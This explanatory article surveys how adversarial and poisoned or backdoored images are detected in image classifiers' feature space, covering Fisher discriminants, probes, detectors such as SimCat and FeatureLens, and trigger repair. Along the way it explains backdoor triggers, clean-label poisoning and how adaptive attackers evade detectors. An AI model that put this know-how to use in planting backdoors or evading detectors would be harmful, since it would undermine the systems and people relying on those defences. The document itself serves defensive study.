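# Detecting adversarial and poisoned images by separating them from clean ones in feature space

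## What are adversarial and poisoned images, and what does it mean to separate them?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog, fish or stop sign. It learns to do this from a training set of labelled pictures. An attacker can try to cause wrong answers by altering a picture given to the finished classifier, which produces an adversarial example, or by slipping altered or mislabelled pictures, called poisoned images, into the training set. Biggio and Roli's survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these attacks evasion and poisoning, and traces the earliest work to spam filters in 2004. Many defences use the numbers that the network computes internally for each picture instead of its pixels, in the hope that these numbers place attacked images apart from clean ones.

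### Feature vectors, class means and covariance

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, split a classifying network into two parts. The first part, everything before the last layer, is a function $h$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of $p$ numbers, the feature vector $h(x)$. The second part, the last layer, computes one score per class, $Wh(x)+b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a vector of offsets. The network outputs the class with the highest score. Feature space is the $p$-dimensional space that contains the feature vectors. Because the last layer is linear, the boundary between any two classes in this space is flat.

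Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, but two are enough to show the statistics. Suppose four cat pictures have the feature vectors (1,1), (2,3), (4,3) and (5,5). Their average, the class mean, is (3,3). The covariance matrix averages the products of their deviations from that mean:

$$\Sigma_{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the two features, and the off-diagonal 2 is their covariance, which is positive because they tend to rise together. The variance in any direction is $u^\top\Sigma u$, where $u$ is a vector of length one pointing that way. It is 4.25 in the direction where both features increase equally and 0.25 perpendicular to it, so the cloud is long and thin. A new picture at (4,2) is closer to the mean than one at (5,5), 1.4 units away compared with 2.8, but it is more unusual because it is almost three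 standard deviations out in the thin direction, while (5,5) is about 1.4 out in the long one.

Now add four dog pictures in a cloud of the same shape around (7,1). Papyan and colleagues use a standard identity, that total covariance equals the covariance within classes plus the covariance between class means. For the eight pictures it reads

$$\begin{pmatrix}6.5&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

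The two features are strongly correlated within each class but look uncorrelated when the classes are pooled. A detector that subtracts one overall mean therefore works with a different correlation from one that subtracts each class's own mean.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image collections and found that, when training continues after the training error has reached zero, the within-class covariance shrinks towards zero and the class means become equally distant from one another. They measured this on training images, which the network had already fitted, so new photographs may not cluster as tightly. If they did, a detector could treat any image far from every class mean as suspect. The effect could even make poisoned training images harder to detect, because a complete collapse would pull them onto the mean of their labelled class, together with the clean images.

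### What the attacks look like

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Their best-known picture, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, is a photograph of a panda that the network classifies as a gibbon after the change. They computed the change from the training cost $J$, which measures how wrong the network's output is:

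$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The effect is large because these small changes add up. If a unit in the network sums $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon mn$. With 100,000 inputs and weights around 0.01, that is a shift of 7. An image can therefore look unchanged to a person but move far enough in feature space for a detector to find it there.

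Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the change must be as small as possible. They point out that an attacker who can make a larger change will try to make the classifier choose the wrong class with maximum confidence.

Backdoor poisons are training images that carry a mark, called the trigger, and the label of a class the attacker chose, called the target class. A model trained on them learns to assign images with the trigger to that class. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that classified ordinary stop signs correctly but labeled a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. The note was the trigger and "speed limit" was the target class. Accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 1%, so a user who checks the model on ordinary images has little reason to suspect an attack.

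A human who looks through that training set could notice a stop sign with the wrong label. Clean-label poisons close off that check. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took a photograph of a dog, $b$, and a particular photograph of a fish, $t$, and searched for an image $p$ that looks like the dog but has the features of the fish:

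$$p=\arg\min_x \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\|x-b\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the feature extractor, and $\beta$ sets how closely the result must resemble the dog. A person correctly labels the result "dog". When the last layer trains on it, the decision boundary rotates to put this image among the dogs, so the fish next to it in feature space is classified as a dog too. One poisoned image was enough in all 1,099 trials. The setting favored the attack, though, because the experiments kept the feature extractor fixed and retrained only the last layer, with more weights than training images.

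These categories overlap, because one describes what the poison does and the other describes whether its label has been changed. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) covers both backdoors with changed labels and clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker stamps the trigger on pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves every label alone. The dog and fish attack, by contrast, has no trigger.

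### Judging one image, or cleaning a whole training set

A defender against adversarial examples usually has a trusted model, trained on clean data and with fixed weights, as well as clean images that show what normal features look like. Images arrive one at a time, and the defender must decide whether each is adversarial before the system acts on it.

A defender cleaning a training set has all the images at once and time to examine them, but has no trusted model and often no trusted images. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) sets out the usual procedure, which is to train a network on the suspect data, use it to compute the features of every training image, remove the images whose features are unusual for their class, and train again from scratch. Any poisoned images in the data have therefore influenced the features used to detect them.

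Training a network on poisoned images can make them easier or harder to separate from clean ones in its features. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies a trigger because the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label, so a single altered pixel that is lost among the raw pixel values stands out in the features. Shafahi and colleagues saw nearly the opposite. They altered a picture of a frog so that its features in a clean network matched those of an airplane. After they retrained all the layers with that picture in the training set, its features lay among those of other frogs. A defender would therefore have seen that the picture was out of place in the clean network's features, but not in the retrained network's. Whether poison separates in feature space can depend on which network computed the features, so a claim that it does is incomplete without that information.

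### Three meanings of "separable"

Papers in this area use the word for claims of very different strength.

In the weakest sense of separation, there is a direction $w$ and a threshold $c$ for which $w\cdot h(x)$ is above $c$ for nearly all attacked images and below it for nearly all clean ones. We call this separable in principle. On a small sample it means almost nothing. The dog and fish classifier of Shafahi and colleagues had 2,048 weights and 1,801 training images, and with more unknowns than equations, some set of weights fits any labels perfectly. A defender with fewer images than features can likewise separate images that were split into two groups at random. The direction has to work on images that were not used to choose it.

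Separable with labels means that a defender can learn the separating direction, or a curved boundary, from known examples of the attack. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) froze a trained classifier, made an adversarial copy of every training image, and labelled originals 0 and copies 1. They then trained a small second network on the classifier's internal features to tell originals from copies. Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the direction with the widest gap between group means relative to the spread within the groups, needs the same kind of labels. These labels are easy to get for adversarial examples because the defender can generate the attack, though the next attacker may use a different one. They are missing for a poisoned training set because the defender doesn't know which images are poisoned.

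The strongest claim is that poisoned and clean images can be separated without labels marking which are which. The defender has only the mixed set and must find the division in it. If we add two poisoned images labelled "cat", at (4,2) and (5,3), to the four clean cats, the first feature minus the second is 2 for both poisoned images and at most 1 for the clean ones, so a line separates the two groups perfectly. A defender without labels might instead look for outliers along the direction in which the six points spread most. That direction rises at about 36 degrees, close to the long axis of the clean cloud, and along it both poisoned images fall between clean ones. The defender would throw away the two points farthest from the average, (1,1) and (5,5), which are both clean.

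The same gap appears with real images. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) fitted a boundary with the true labels and still found a difference between clean images and poisoned images that label-free cleaning had missed.

Detecting poisoned images without labels therefore requires an assumption about what they look like. Qi and colleagues examine latent separability, the assumption that clean and poisoned images of the target class form separate clusters in the features of the poisoned network, while every other class forms a single cluster. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something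 else then pushed the trained network towards "cat". Nothing in such a data set shows whether the hats are an attack or an ordinary feature of the cat pictures. They also note that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball", although nobody planted that trigger. If the data alone cannot distinguish a trigger from a rare but legitimate feature, the accuracy of a label-free detector depends on its assumption about how the two differ.

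### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each image a score and flag those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. A defender can set the threshold using only clean images. For example, *Feature Squeezing* (2017) picks a value that no more than 5% of them exceed. The false positive rate may differ on new images, so *PASA* (2024) measures it again on test data.

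AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two attacked images score 3.5 and 6 and four clean ones score 1, 2, 4 and 5, the attacked image scores higher in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

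For training sets, Qi and colleagues use the elimination rate, the share of poisoned images removed, and the sacrifice rate, the share of clean images lost with them. A backdoor can still work after most of the poison is removed, so they also retrain on the cleaned data and measure how often the trigger works. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 150 poisoned images with a blended-in trigger made the model assign 89.0% of triggered test images to the target class. With 50 poisoned images the figure was still 69.7%, so removing two thirds of the poison may achieve little.

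None of these figures depends on how common attacks are, and in use that matters enormously. Take 100,000 images of which 1 in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 95 of the 100 attacked images. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Of 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or 1.9%. This share is the detector's precision, and with $\pi$ for the fraction of images under attack it is

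$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

On a test set that is half attacked, the same detector has a precision of 95%. If only 1 in 1,000 images were attacked, its false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for even half of its alarms to be real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer networks and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for a detector. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision for this reason, but warns that precision is also misleading if attacks are more common in the test set than in real life. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same argument for synthetic media, where precision can change more than tenfold with the base rate while AUROC stays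 the same.

False alarms are less of a problem when cleaning a training set, though they are still common. Tran and colleagues planted 250 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. With the same 95% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, about half of the images flagged in that class would be poisoned. But the defender does not know which class is poisoned, and checking the other nine would add another 2,250 false alarms. These false alarms remove clean training images, which a large data set can often spare.

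### Static and adaptive attackers

A detection rate also depends on what the attacker knew. Metzen and colleagues call an adversary static if it has access to the classifier alone, and dynamic if it has the detector as well; "adaptive" is now the usual word. Where a static attacker raises the classifier's cost $J_{\text{cls}}$, their dynamic one raises

$$(1-\sigma)J_{\text{cls}}+\sigma J_{\text{det}}$$

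where $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's cost for the correct verdict, "adversarial", and $\sigma$ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. They note that this presumes a lot, since a system has to show users its classifications but can keep the detector's output to itself.

That is a fair description of many attackers, but a poor basis for calling a detector secure. Biggio and Roli recall a malware detector from 2013 that an attack evaded in only 0.025% of cases. Its designers attributed this to their classifier being nonlinear, but the attack was suited to linear classifiers. The same designers later used an attack built for nonlinear classifiers and showed that detectors of this kind were vulnerable.

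Poisoners can adapt too, but in the setting that Qi and colleagues study, they must choose their images before the detector's feature space exists. The attacker controls a small part of the training data, and the victim then trains a new network from scratch.

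## How does a linear discriminant find the best separating direction?

A defender with examples of both clean and attacked images can use Fisher's linear discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in 1936, to find a direction $w$ for separating the two. An image's score is its position along $w$, and the detector flags images whose scores are above a threshold. *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023) describes the criterion for choosing $w$ as a signal-to-noise ratio.

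### Fisher's ratio

Write $z$ for a feature vector, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ for the mean feature vectors of the clean and attacked images, and $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ for their difference. Suppose for now that both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. In practice the defender estimates it by subtracting each group's own mean and pooling what is left, as in *Sparse quadratic classification rules via linear dimension reduction* (2017). Along $w$, the average scores of the two groups differ by $w^\top\delta$, and the scores within each group have variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. Fisher's ratio is

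$$J(w)=\frac{(w^\top\delta)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

Doubling the length of $w$ multiplies the top and bottom by four, so only the direction matters.

The easiest way to find the maximum is to whiten the features first. Multiplying every feature vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns each group into a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction, and the difference of means becomes $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. With $v=\Sigma^{1/2}w$, the ratio is

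$$J=\frac{(v^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta)^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

In a round cloud no direction is noisier than another, so the best choice of $v$ points straight from one mean to the other. Undoing the whitening gives

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\delta,\qquad J_{\max}=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\Delta^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the means, which counts distance in units of the spread in each direction.

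The cat pictures from the previous section show what the inverse covariance does. The four clean ones were at (1,1), (2,3), (4,3) and (5,5), and the two poisoned ones were at (4,2) and (5,3). The difference of means is (1.5, −0.5). Along that direction, the clean picture at (5,5) gets the same score as the poisoned one at (4,2), so no threshold separates the groups. The inverse covariance corrects this by giving less weight to the direction in which the cat pictures vary most. The result is Fisher's direction, which is proportional to (1, −1.06), almost the same as the "first feature minus second" that separated the groups before.

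### When no other rule does better

Fisher's ratio is one reasonable criterion among many, but for one kind of data it gives the best rule there is. Suppose both groups are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. The rule with the fewest errors compares how probable $z$ is under each group, weighted by how common the groups are. The logarithm of each density contains the term $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$. Because the covariance is shared, this term cancels when we subtract one from the other, and what remains is linear in $z$:

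$$\log\frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\left(z-\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

The weight vector is Fisher's. The rule flags an image when this score exceeds $\log(\pi_0/\pi_1)$, where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the shares of clean and attacked images. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019) also concludes that the linear discriminant is the optimal classifier when the groups are Gaussian with equal covariances, so a deep network trained on the same features could at best match it in that case.

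*Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) points out that Fisher's derivation did not assume Gaussian data. On non-Gaussian data, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ still maximises the ratio, but a curved boundary may make fewer errors. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, as a later section discusses. In the extreme case, the two groups have the same mean but different spreads, so $\delta=0$. *StatPatternRecognition*, a paper on a statistics package for particle physics, calls the linear discriminant useless in this case, although a quadratic rule can work well.

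### One data set, several directions

Suppose clean images have mean (0,0) and attacked images have mean (1,1). The two groups are the same size, and within each group the features are uncorrelated, with variance 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The difference of means is (1,1), and dividing each entry by the corresponding feature's variance gives the discriminant (0.25, 4).

The square root of Fisher's ratio measures how well a direction separates the two groups. It is the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the scores are Gaussian and the threshold is halfway between the two averages, each group's error rate is the probability that a score falls more than half the gap from its group's average, toward the other group.

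| Direction | Weights | Gap in standard deviations | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | (0.25, 4) | 2.06 | 15% | 0.93 |
| Second feature alone | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 16% | 0.92 |
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 0.97 | 31% | 0.75 |
| Axis of greatest variance | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 40% | 0.64 |

The attack moves both features by the same amount, but a shift of 1 is half a standard deviation in the first feature and two standard deviations in the second. The difference of means weights the features equally, so noise from the first swamps the signal, which is almost entirely in the second. The axis of greatest variance is worse, because it keeps the noisy feature and drops the informative one. Finding that axis from mixed, unlabeled data hardly helps. It then tilts about four degrees towards the second feature, and the error is still 39%.

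The discriminant does only slightly better than the second feature alone because the first feature adds little. If the two variances had been equal, the discriminant would have pointed the same way as the difference of means. Braun (2025) makes this point about the internal activations of language models in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and illustrates the case where the directions differ with two groups that overlap heavily along the line through their means, although a line at a different angle separates them fairly well.

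The 15% also depends on the groups being equally common. If 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, the direction stays the same but the threshold on the log-ratio score rises from 0 to $\log 999$, about 6.9. Attacked images have an average score of 2.1 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so the rule with the fewest errors would now flag only 1% of them. A defender who considers a missed attack worse than a false alarm will set the threshold lower and get more false alarms.

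### Logistic regression and support vector machines

Fisher's method describes the two clouds and derives a boundary from the description. Two common alternatives look for the boundary directly. Logistic regression models the probability that an image is attacked as

$$P(\text{attacked}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top z+b)}}$$

and picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. This assumes only that the log-odds are linear in the features. The Gaussian case with shared covariance satisfies that assumption exactly, so with enough data logistic regression finds the same direction there. It generally needs more images to get there, because it ignores what the shape of the clouds could have told it.

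A linear support vector machine gives the two groups the labels $y_i=\pm1$ and minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)\bigr)$$

The first term favours a wide margin between the groups. The second penalises images that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of it, and $C$ controls the strength of this penalty.

Outliers affect the three methods differently. Suppose one clean image has extreme features that put it far from the boundary, on the correct side. It shifts the clean mean and inflates the covariance, so it can noticeably rotate Fisher's direction. It has little effect on logistic regression, which already gives that image a near-zero probability of being adversarial or poisoned, and no effect on the support vector machine. Network features are often far from Gaussian, which is a practical reason why most published detectors of this kind use logistic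 regression or a support vector machine.

### When features outnumber images

All three methods can fail badly when there are few images, and with network features there usually are. The dog and fish classifier already had enough weights to fit any labels at all. In general, if a defender has $n$ images with $p$ features each, requiring a score of +1 for attacked images and −1 for clean ones gives $n$ equations,

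$$w^\top z_i+b=y_i$$

in $p+1$ unknowns. They have a solution for every list of labels if $n\le p+1$ and no equation is a combination of the others, so with 2,048 features a perfect split of up to 2,049 images is guaranteed in advance. The guarantee ends there but the problem does not: for random labels, a perfect split is still as likely as not at 4,098 images.

*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) proves such a result for two-layer networks with random weights. When there are many more pixels than images, the proof uses a direction perpendicular to every clean image in the sample. Those images all score zero, so only the added noise can change the score. A new clean photograph need not be perpendicular to that direction, so the theorem does not establish a false positive rate for a defender.

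Fisher's formula fails when the feature space has more than $n-2$ dimensions, where $n$ is the total number of images in the two groups. The pooled covariance $\Sigma$ then has zero estimated variance in some directions, so it has no inverse, and the ratio is infinite along any of those directions in which the sample means differ. Even when the inverse exists, the formula gives the largest weights to the directions with the smallest estimated variances, which are the most likely to be underestimated by chance.

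Covariance shrinkage reduces this problem by mixing the estimate with a round one:

$$\hat\Sigma_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\hat\Sigma+\gamma\,\bar\sigma^2 I$$

Here $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance over all features and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose $\bar\sigma^2$ is 2, and a handful of images happen to have such similar values for one feature that its estimated variance is 0.0001. Fisher's formula multiplies that feature's mean difference by 10,000. Setting $\gamma=0.1$ reduces this factor to about 5.

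At $\gamma=1$ the method ignores the covariance and returns the difference of means, so intermediate values of $\gamma$ give directions between those in the first and third rows of the table above. In that example the true covariance is known, so shrinkage can only increase the error. Setting $\gamma=0.1$ raises it from 15.1% to 15.6%, and $\gamma=0.5$ raises it to 23%. A little shrinkage therefore adds little error when it isn't needed, and it protects against a poor estimate of the covariance when it is. Logistic regression gets similar protection from a penalty on $\|w\|^2$, which the support vector machine's objective already includes.

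Shrinkage does not repair the means, and *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* names unreliable means alongside unreliable covariances as the two obstacles. A rough calculation shows how much they matter. Keep the Mahalanobis distance of the worked example, $\Delta=2.06$, but place it in a space of $p$ features, and let the defender know the covariance exactly while estimating each mean from $n$ images. The error is then about

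$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2+2p/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. For 2,048 features and 25 images per group this is 43%, barely better than guessing. For 2,500 images per group it is 19%. The same attack, equally visible in principle, is nearly undetectable from a small sample unless it shifts features by much more than this or the defender has another way to narrow the search.

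A defender can use matched pairs by attacking each clean image and averaging the differences in features between the attacked copies and their originals. Each subtraction cancels the content of the photograph, so the only remaining noise is variation in how the attack shifts the features.

The discriminant should be tested on data that played no part in the fitting. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) uses five-fold cross-validation, which splits the images into five parts, fits on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. For adversarial images, a photograph and its attacked copy should also stay on the same side of the split, so that no test image is a version of a training image. A defender who uses the held-out images to choose the layer, the threshold or $\gamma$ needs another untouched set for the final result.

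### A detector from a handful of examples

Moayeri and Feizi, in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, tested how few labelled attacks a linear detector needs. Their method, SimCat, uses features from SimCLR, a network trained without class labels to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph. SimCLR maps each image to 2,048 numbers and stays fixed throughout. They fit a penalised logistic regression to these numbers, with 2,048 weights and one offset.

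They chose SimCLR because of a study in which people looked at clean and attacked images side by side. The further an attack moved an image in SimCLR's feature space, the more often people noticed the change, with a correlation of 0.85.

The attack used on SVHN, a collection of small photographs of house numbers, was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the small gradient steps of the previous section while keeping the total change within a limit. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, two clean-and-attacked pairs gave 77.3% accuracy on new images, where chance is 50%. Five pairs gave 82.5% and fifty gave 94.2%. (The five-pair figure is from the results table; the abstract puts it above 85%.) With five pairs, the same classifier was about 14 percentage points less accurate on features from a network trained with class labels. When the attack limited the overall length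 of the change instead of the change to each pixel, five pairs gave only 71.9%.

These results are surprisingly good for ten training images in a space of 2,048 dimensions, where we would expect almost nothing from the calculation above. PGD must shift these features by a large amount or very consistently. Pairing does not seem to explain the results, because Moayeri and Feizi found that unrelated clean images worked as well in practice.

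Detection was harder on ImageNet, where one detector had to recognise eight kinds of attack, including some that recolour or warp the picture. Its accuracy rose from 68.5% with five training examples of each attack to 79.2% with a hundred. Even the largest training set had only 1,600 images, fewer than the detector's 2,049 adjustable numbers, so only test accuracy shows how well it works. If the most accurate version is wrong equally often on clean and attacked images, and 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, only about 0.4% of the images it flags are attacked.

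SimCat can also detect clean-label poisons. To make the test difficult, Moayeri and Feizi had the attacker build the poisons in SimCLR's feature space, the same space the detector uses. With ten examples, SimCat reached 85.3% accuracy on bullseye polytope poisons, which surround the target image in feature space. Feature-collision poisons, the type used in the dog and fish attack, were much harder to detect, probably because they are designed to land on the target.

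They then used two detectors to clean a training set before fine-tuning on it. The average success rate of five poisoning attacks fell from 21.8% to 9.7%, and accuracy fell by one point. The strongest attack still succeeded 41% of the time, down from 82%.

### Linear probes inside the classifier

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a fixed network, to test whether that layer contains some piece of information. A probe can serve as a detector if it tests for whether an input has been attacked. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* uses a linear support vector machine as its detector. The machine takes up to 2,048 activations from the last layer before the output, along with the network's sorted output probabilities. Linear support vector machines generalised better in these high-dimensional spaces than ones with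 curved boundaries. The tests covered four attacks and used equal numbers of correctly classified and erroneous inputs. The paper does not claim robustness to other attacks.

Probes can also detect ordinary concepts. If an attack makes a classifier classify a lemon as a tomato, a probe for "sphere" may activate in the late layers, while the same probe in the early layers, which the attack has barely changed, still responds as it would to a lemon. Disagreement between layers would then indicate an attack. This method needs labelled concepts but no labelled attacks. So far, the only evidence for it comes from qualitative tests with a few pictures of fruit and vegetables.

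Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors*, reduced one layer's values to 176 summary statistics, such as how many values are unusually low, and trained a small neural network on them. On CIFAR-10, the network recognised 96% of adversarial images and 93% of clean ones. They observed that one of the statistics, the sum of the absolute standardised values, separated clean images from all the attacks well by itself. They trained and tested the network on the same 11 attacks, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect others.

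### FeatureLens and its separability argument

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics from the image itself, without using the network. Of these, 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, nine describe the balance of fine and coarse detail, two describe edges and texture, and one measures the distance from a reference set of normal images. Three small nonlinear classifiers then learn to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. When training and testing used the same attack, accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.85%.

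Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why this works. Let $\phi(x)$ be the 51 statistics of a clean image and $\phi(x')$ those of its attacked copy. If the distance between them is at least some value that exceeds the normal variation within a class, the theorem states, a linear classifier $f$ exists that gives the two images opposite signs. The construction is

$$w=\phi(x')-\phi(x),\qquad b=-w^\top\phi(x)-\tfrac12\|w\|^2$$

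Substituting gives $f(x)=-\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ and $f(x')=+\tfrac12\|w\|^2$. The signs are opposite, but this is true of any two distinct points, however close, because the boundary is the plane halfway between them. The result does not depend on the condition about normal variation, and the plane is different for every image. A defender cannot use this plane, because drawing it requires both the clean image and its attacked copy.

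A detector needs one $w$ and one $b$ for all images. If the attack shifts every image by the same vector $s$, a single threshold works when the clean images spread over a distance smaller than $\|s\|$ in the direction of $s$. This argument depends entirely on the premise that the shift exceeds normal variation. That premise is close to assuming the conclusion, because Fisher's ratio measures how large the shift is relative to the spread.

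Even when attacks shift images by more than the clean images vary, a straight line may not separate the two groups if the shifts differ in direction from image to image. For example, if all the clean images are at the origin and the attacked ones are at (3,0), (−3,0), (0,3) and (0,−3), each shift has length 3 and the clean variation is zero, but no straight line has the origin on one side and all four attacked points on the other. A circle does separate them, which may be one reason to use curved classifiers.

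An earlier theorem in the paper was meant to show how large the shift is. It shows that the squared size of the shift across all 51 statistics is at least the sum of the squared shifts in two of them. That is true of any vector, and both of those shifts could be zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any shift at all.

The evidence for FeatureLens is therefore its measured accuracy, though one experiment also bears on the premise. On images altered to make vision-language models produce forbidden answers, detection accuracy rose from 86.8% when pixels could change by up to 16/255 to 98.2% when there was no limit. Larger changes were easier to detect, as the premise would suggest, so an attacker who keeps the change small is harder to catch.

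### Attacks missing from the training data

SimCat loses much of its accuracy on attacks it has not seen. Moayeri and Feizi trained detectors on 100 examples of a single attack and tested them on the other seven, with an average accuracy of 64.7%. Accuracy was highest (69.2%) when the training attack was one designed to be hard for people to notice, and lowest (50.2%, about chance) when it was one that works through JPEG compression.

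Training on a wider variety of attacks helped more than training on more examples of each. Detectors trained on five examples from each of seven attacks averaged 66.5% accuracy on the eighth, and with twenty examples of each they averaged 71.1%. But accuracy was 51.1% when the eighth was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. A small change in the image probably shifts the features only slightly, so one would expect a linear detector to perform poorly on this attack.

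FeatureLens did much better in its own tests, with accuracies between 86.2% and 99.6% on unseen attacks. The lowest accuracy came from a detector trained on Carlini–Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial ImageNet images. Its AUROC there was still 0.99, meaning that its scores ranked attacked images above clean ones almost perfectly. Accuracy fell because the threshold was no longer in the right place, which a few labelled examples of the new attack might fix.

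The two sets of results are not directly comparable. FeatureLens had thousands of training images per attack, while SimCat had at most a hundred. Three of FeatureLens's four attacks were also gradient methods that leave similar fine-grained noise, whereas SimCat's eight included recolouring and warping. Compressing or resizing a photograph also changes the statistics of its fine detail, so a user would want to know how often FeatureLens flags clean pictures that have been processed with different software.

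None of these figures covers an attacker who designs images to evade the detector. When Moayeri and Feizi tried this on SimCat, the share of attacked ImageNet images it caught fell to 39%. After they retrained it on such images, it caught 72% under the same kind of attack.

### Repairing an image instead of rejecting it

A direction in feature space can also be used to undo an attack. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) consider a backdoored classifier that is already in use, for example in a car that reads traffic signs. The car still has to read a sign that has a suspicious sticker on it. Once another detector has flagged the image as triggered, FIRE subtracts the trigger's effect from the features to try to recover the correct label.

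The difference of means $\delta$ is a better choice than Fisher's discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ for removing the trigger's effect from the features. The discriminant gives a direction for telling the groups apart, but the trigger moved the features by $\delta$, so the shift to subtract is $\delta$.

Ahlers and colleagues first checked whether one direction per trigger is enough. They trained 21 backdoored networks, using seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs. At five depths in each network, they estimated the average shift in features caused by the known trigger, using 100 images with and without it. Subtracting that shift at the best depth brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in 10 of the 21 networks. In the worst case, accuracy was 84.1% on triggered images and 97.5% on clean ones. Without the subtraction,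 accuracy on triggered images was below 10% in all but one network, where the backdoor had not trained properly.

The best depth for repair varied a lot with the attack. For a trigger blended faintly across the whole CIFAR-10 image, repair gave 93.0% accuracy at the first position and 50.6% at the last. For a trigger that changes from image to image, accuracy was 2.7% at the first position and 88.1% at the last. Detectors that use only the last layer before the output may therefore be using a poorly suited layer for some triggers.

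In use, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the best depth. FIRE starts with 100 clean images and updates its estimate of the trigger direction as flagged images arrive. It subtracts the mean of the clean images from the mean of the flagged ones, does the same with the mean of blurred and recoloured copies of the flagged images, and averages the two differences. The second difference relies on blurring and recolouring damaging the trigger more than the rest of the image. FIRE then subtracts the estimate at each depth in turn and stops at the first one where the predicted class changes.

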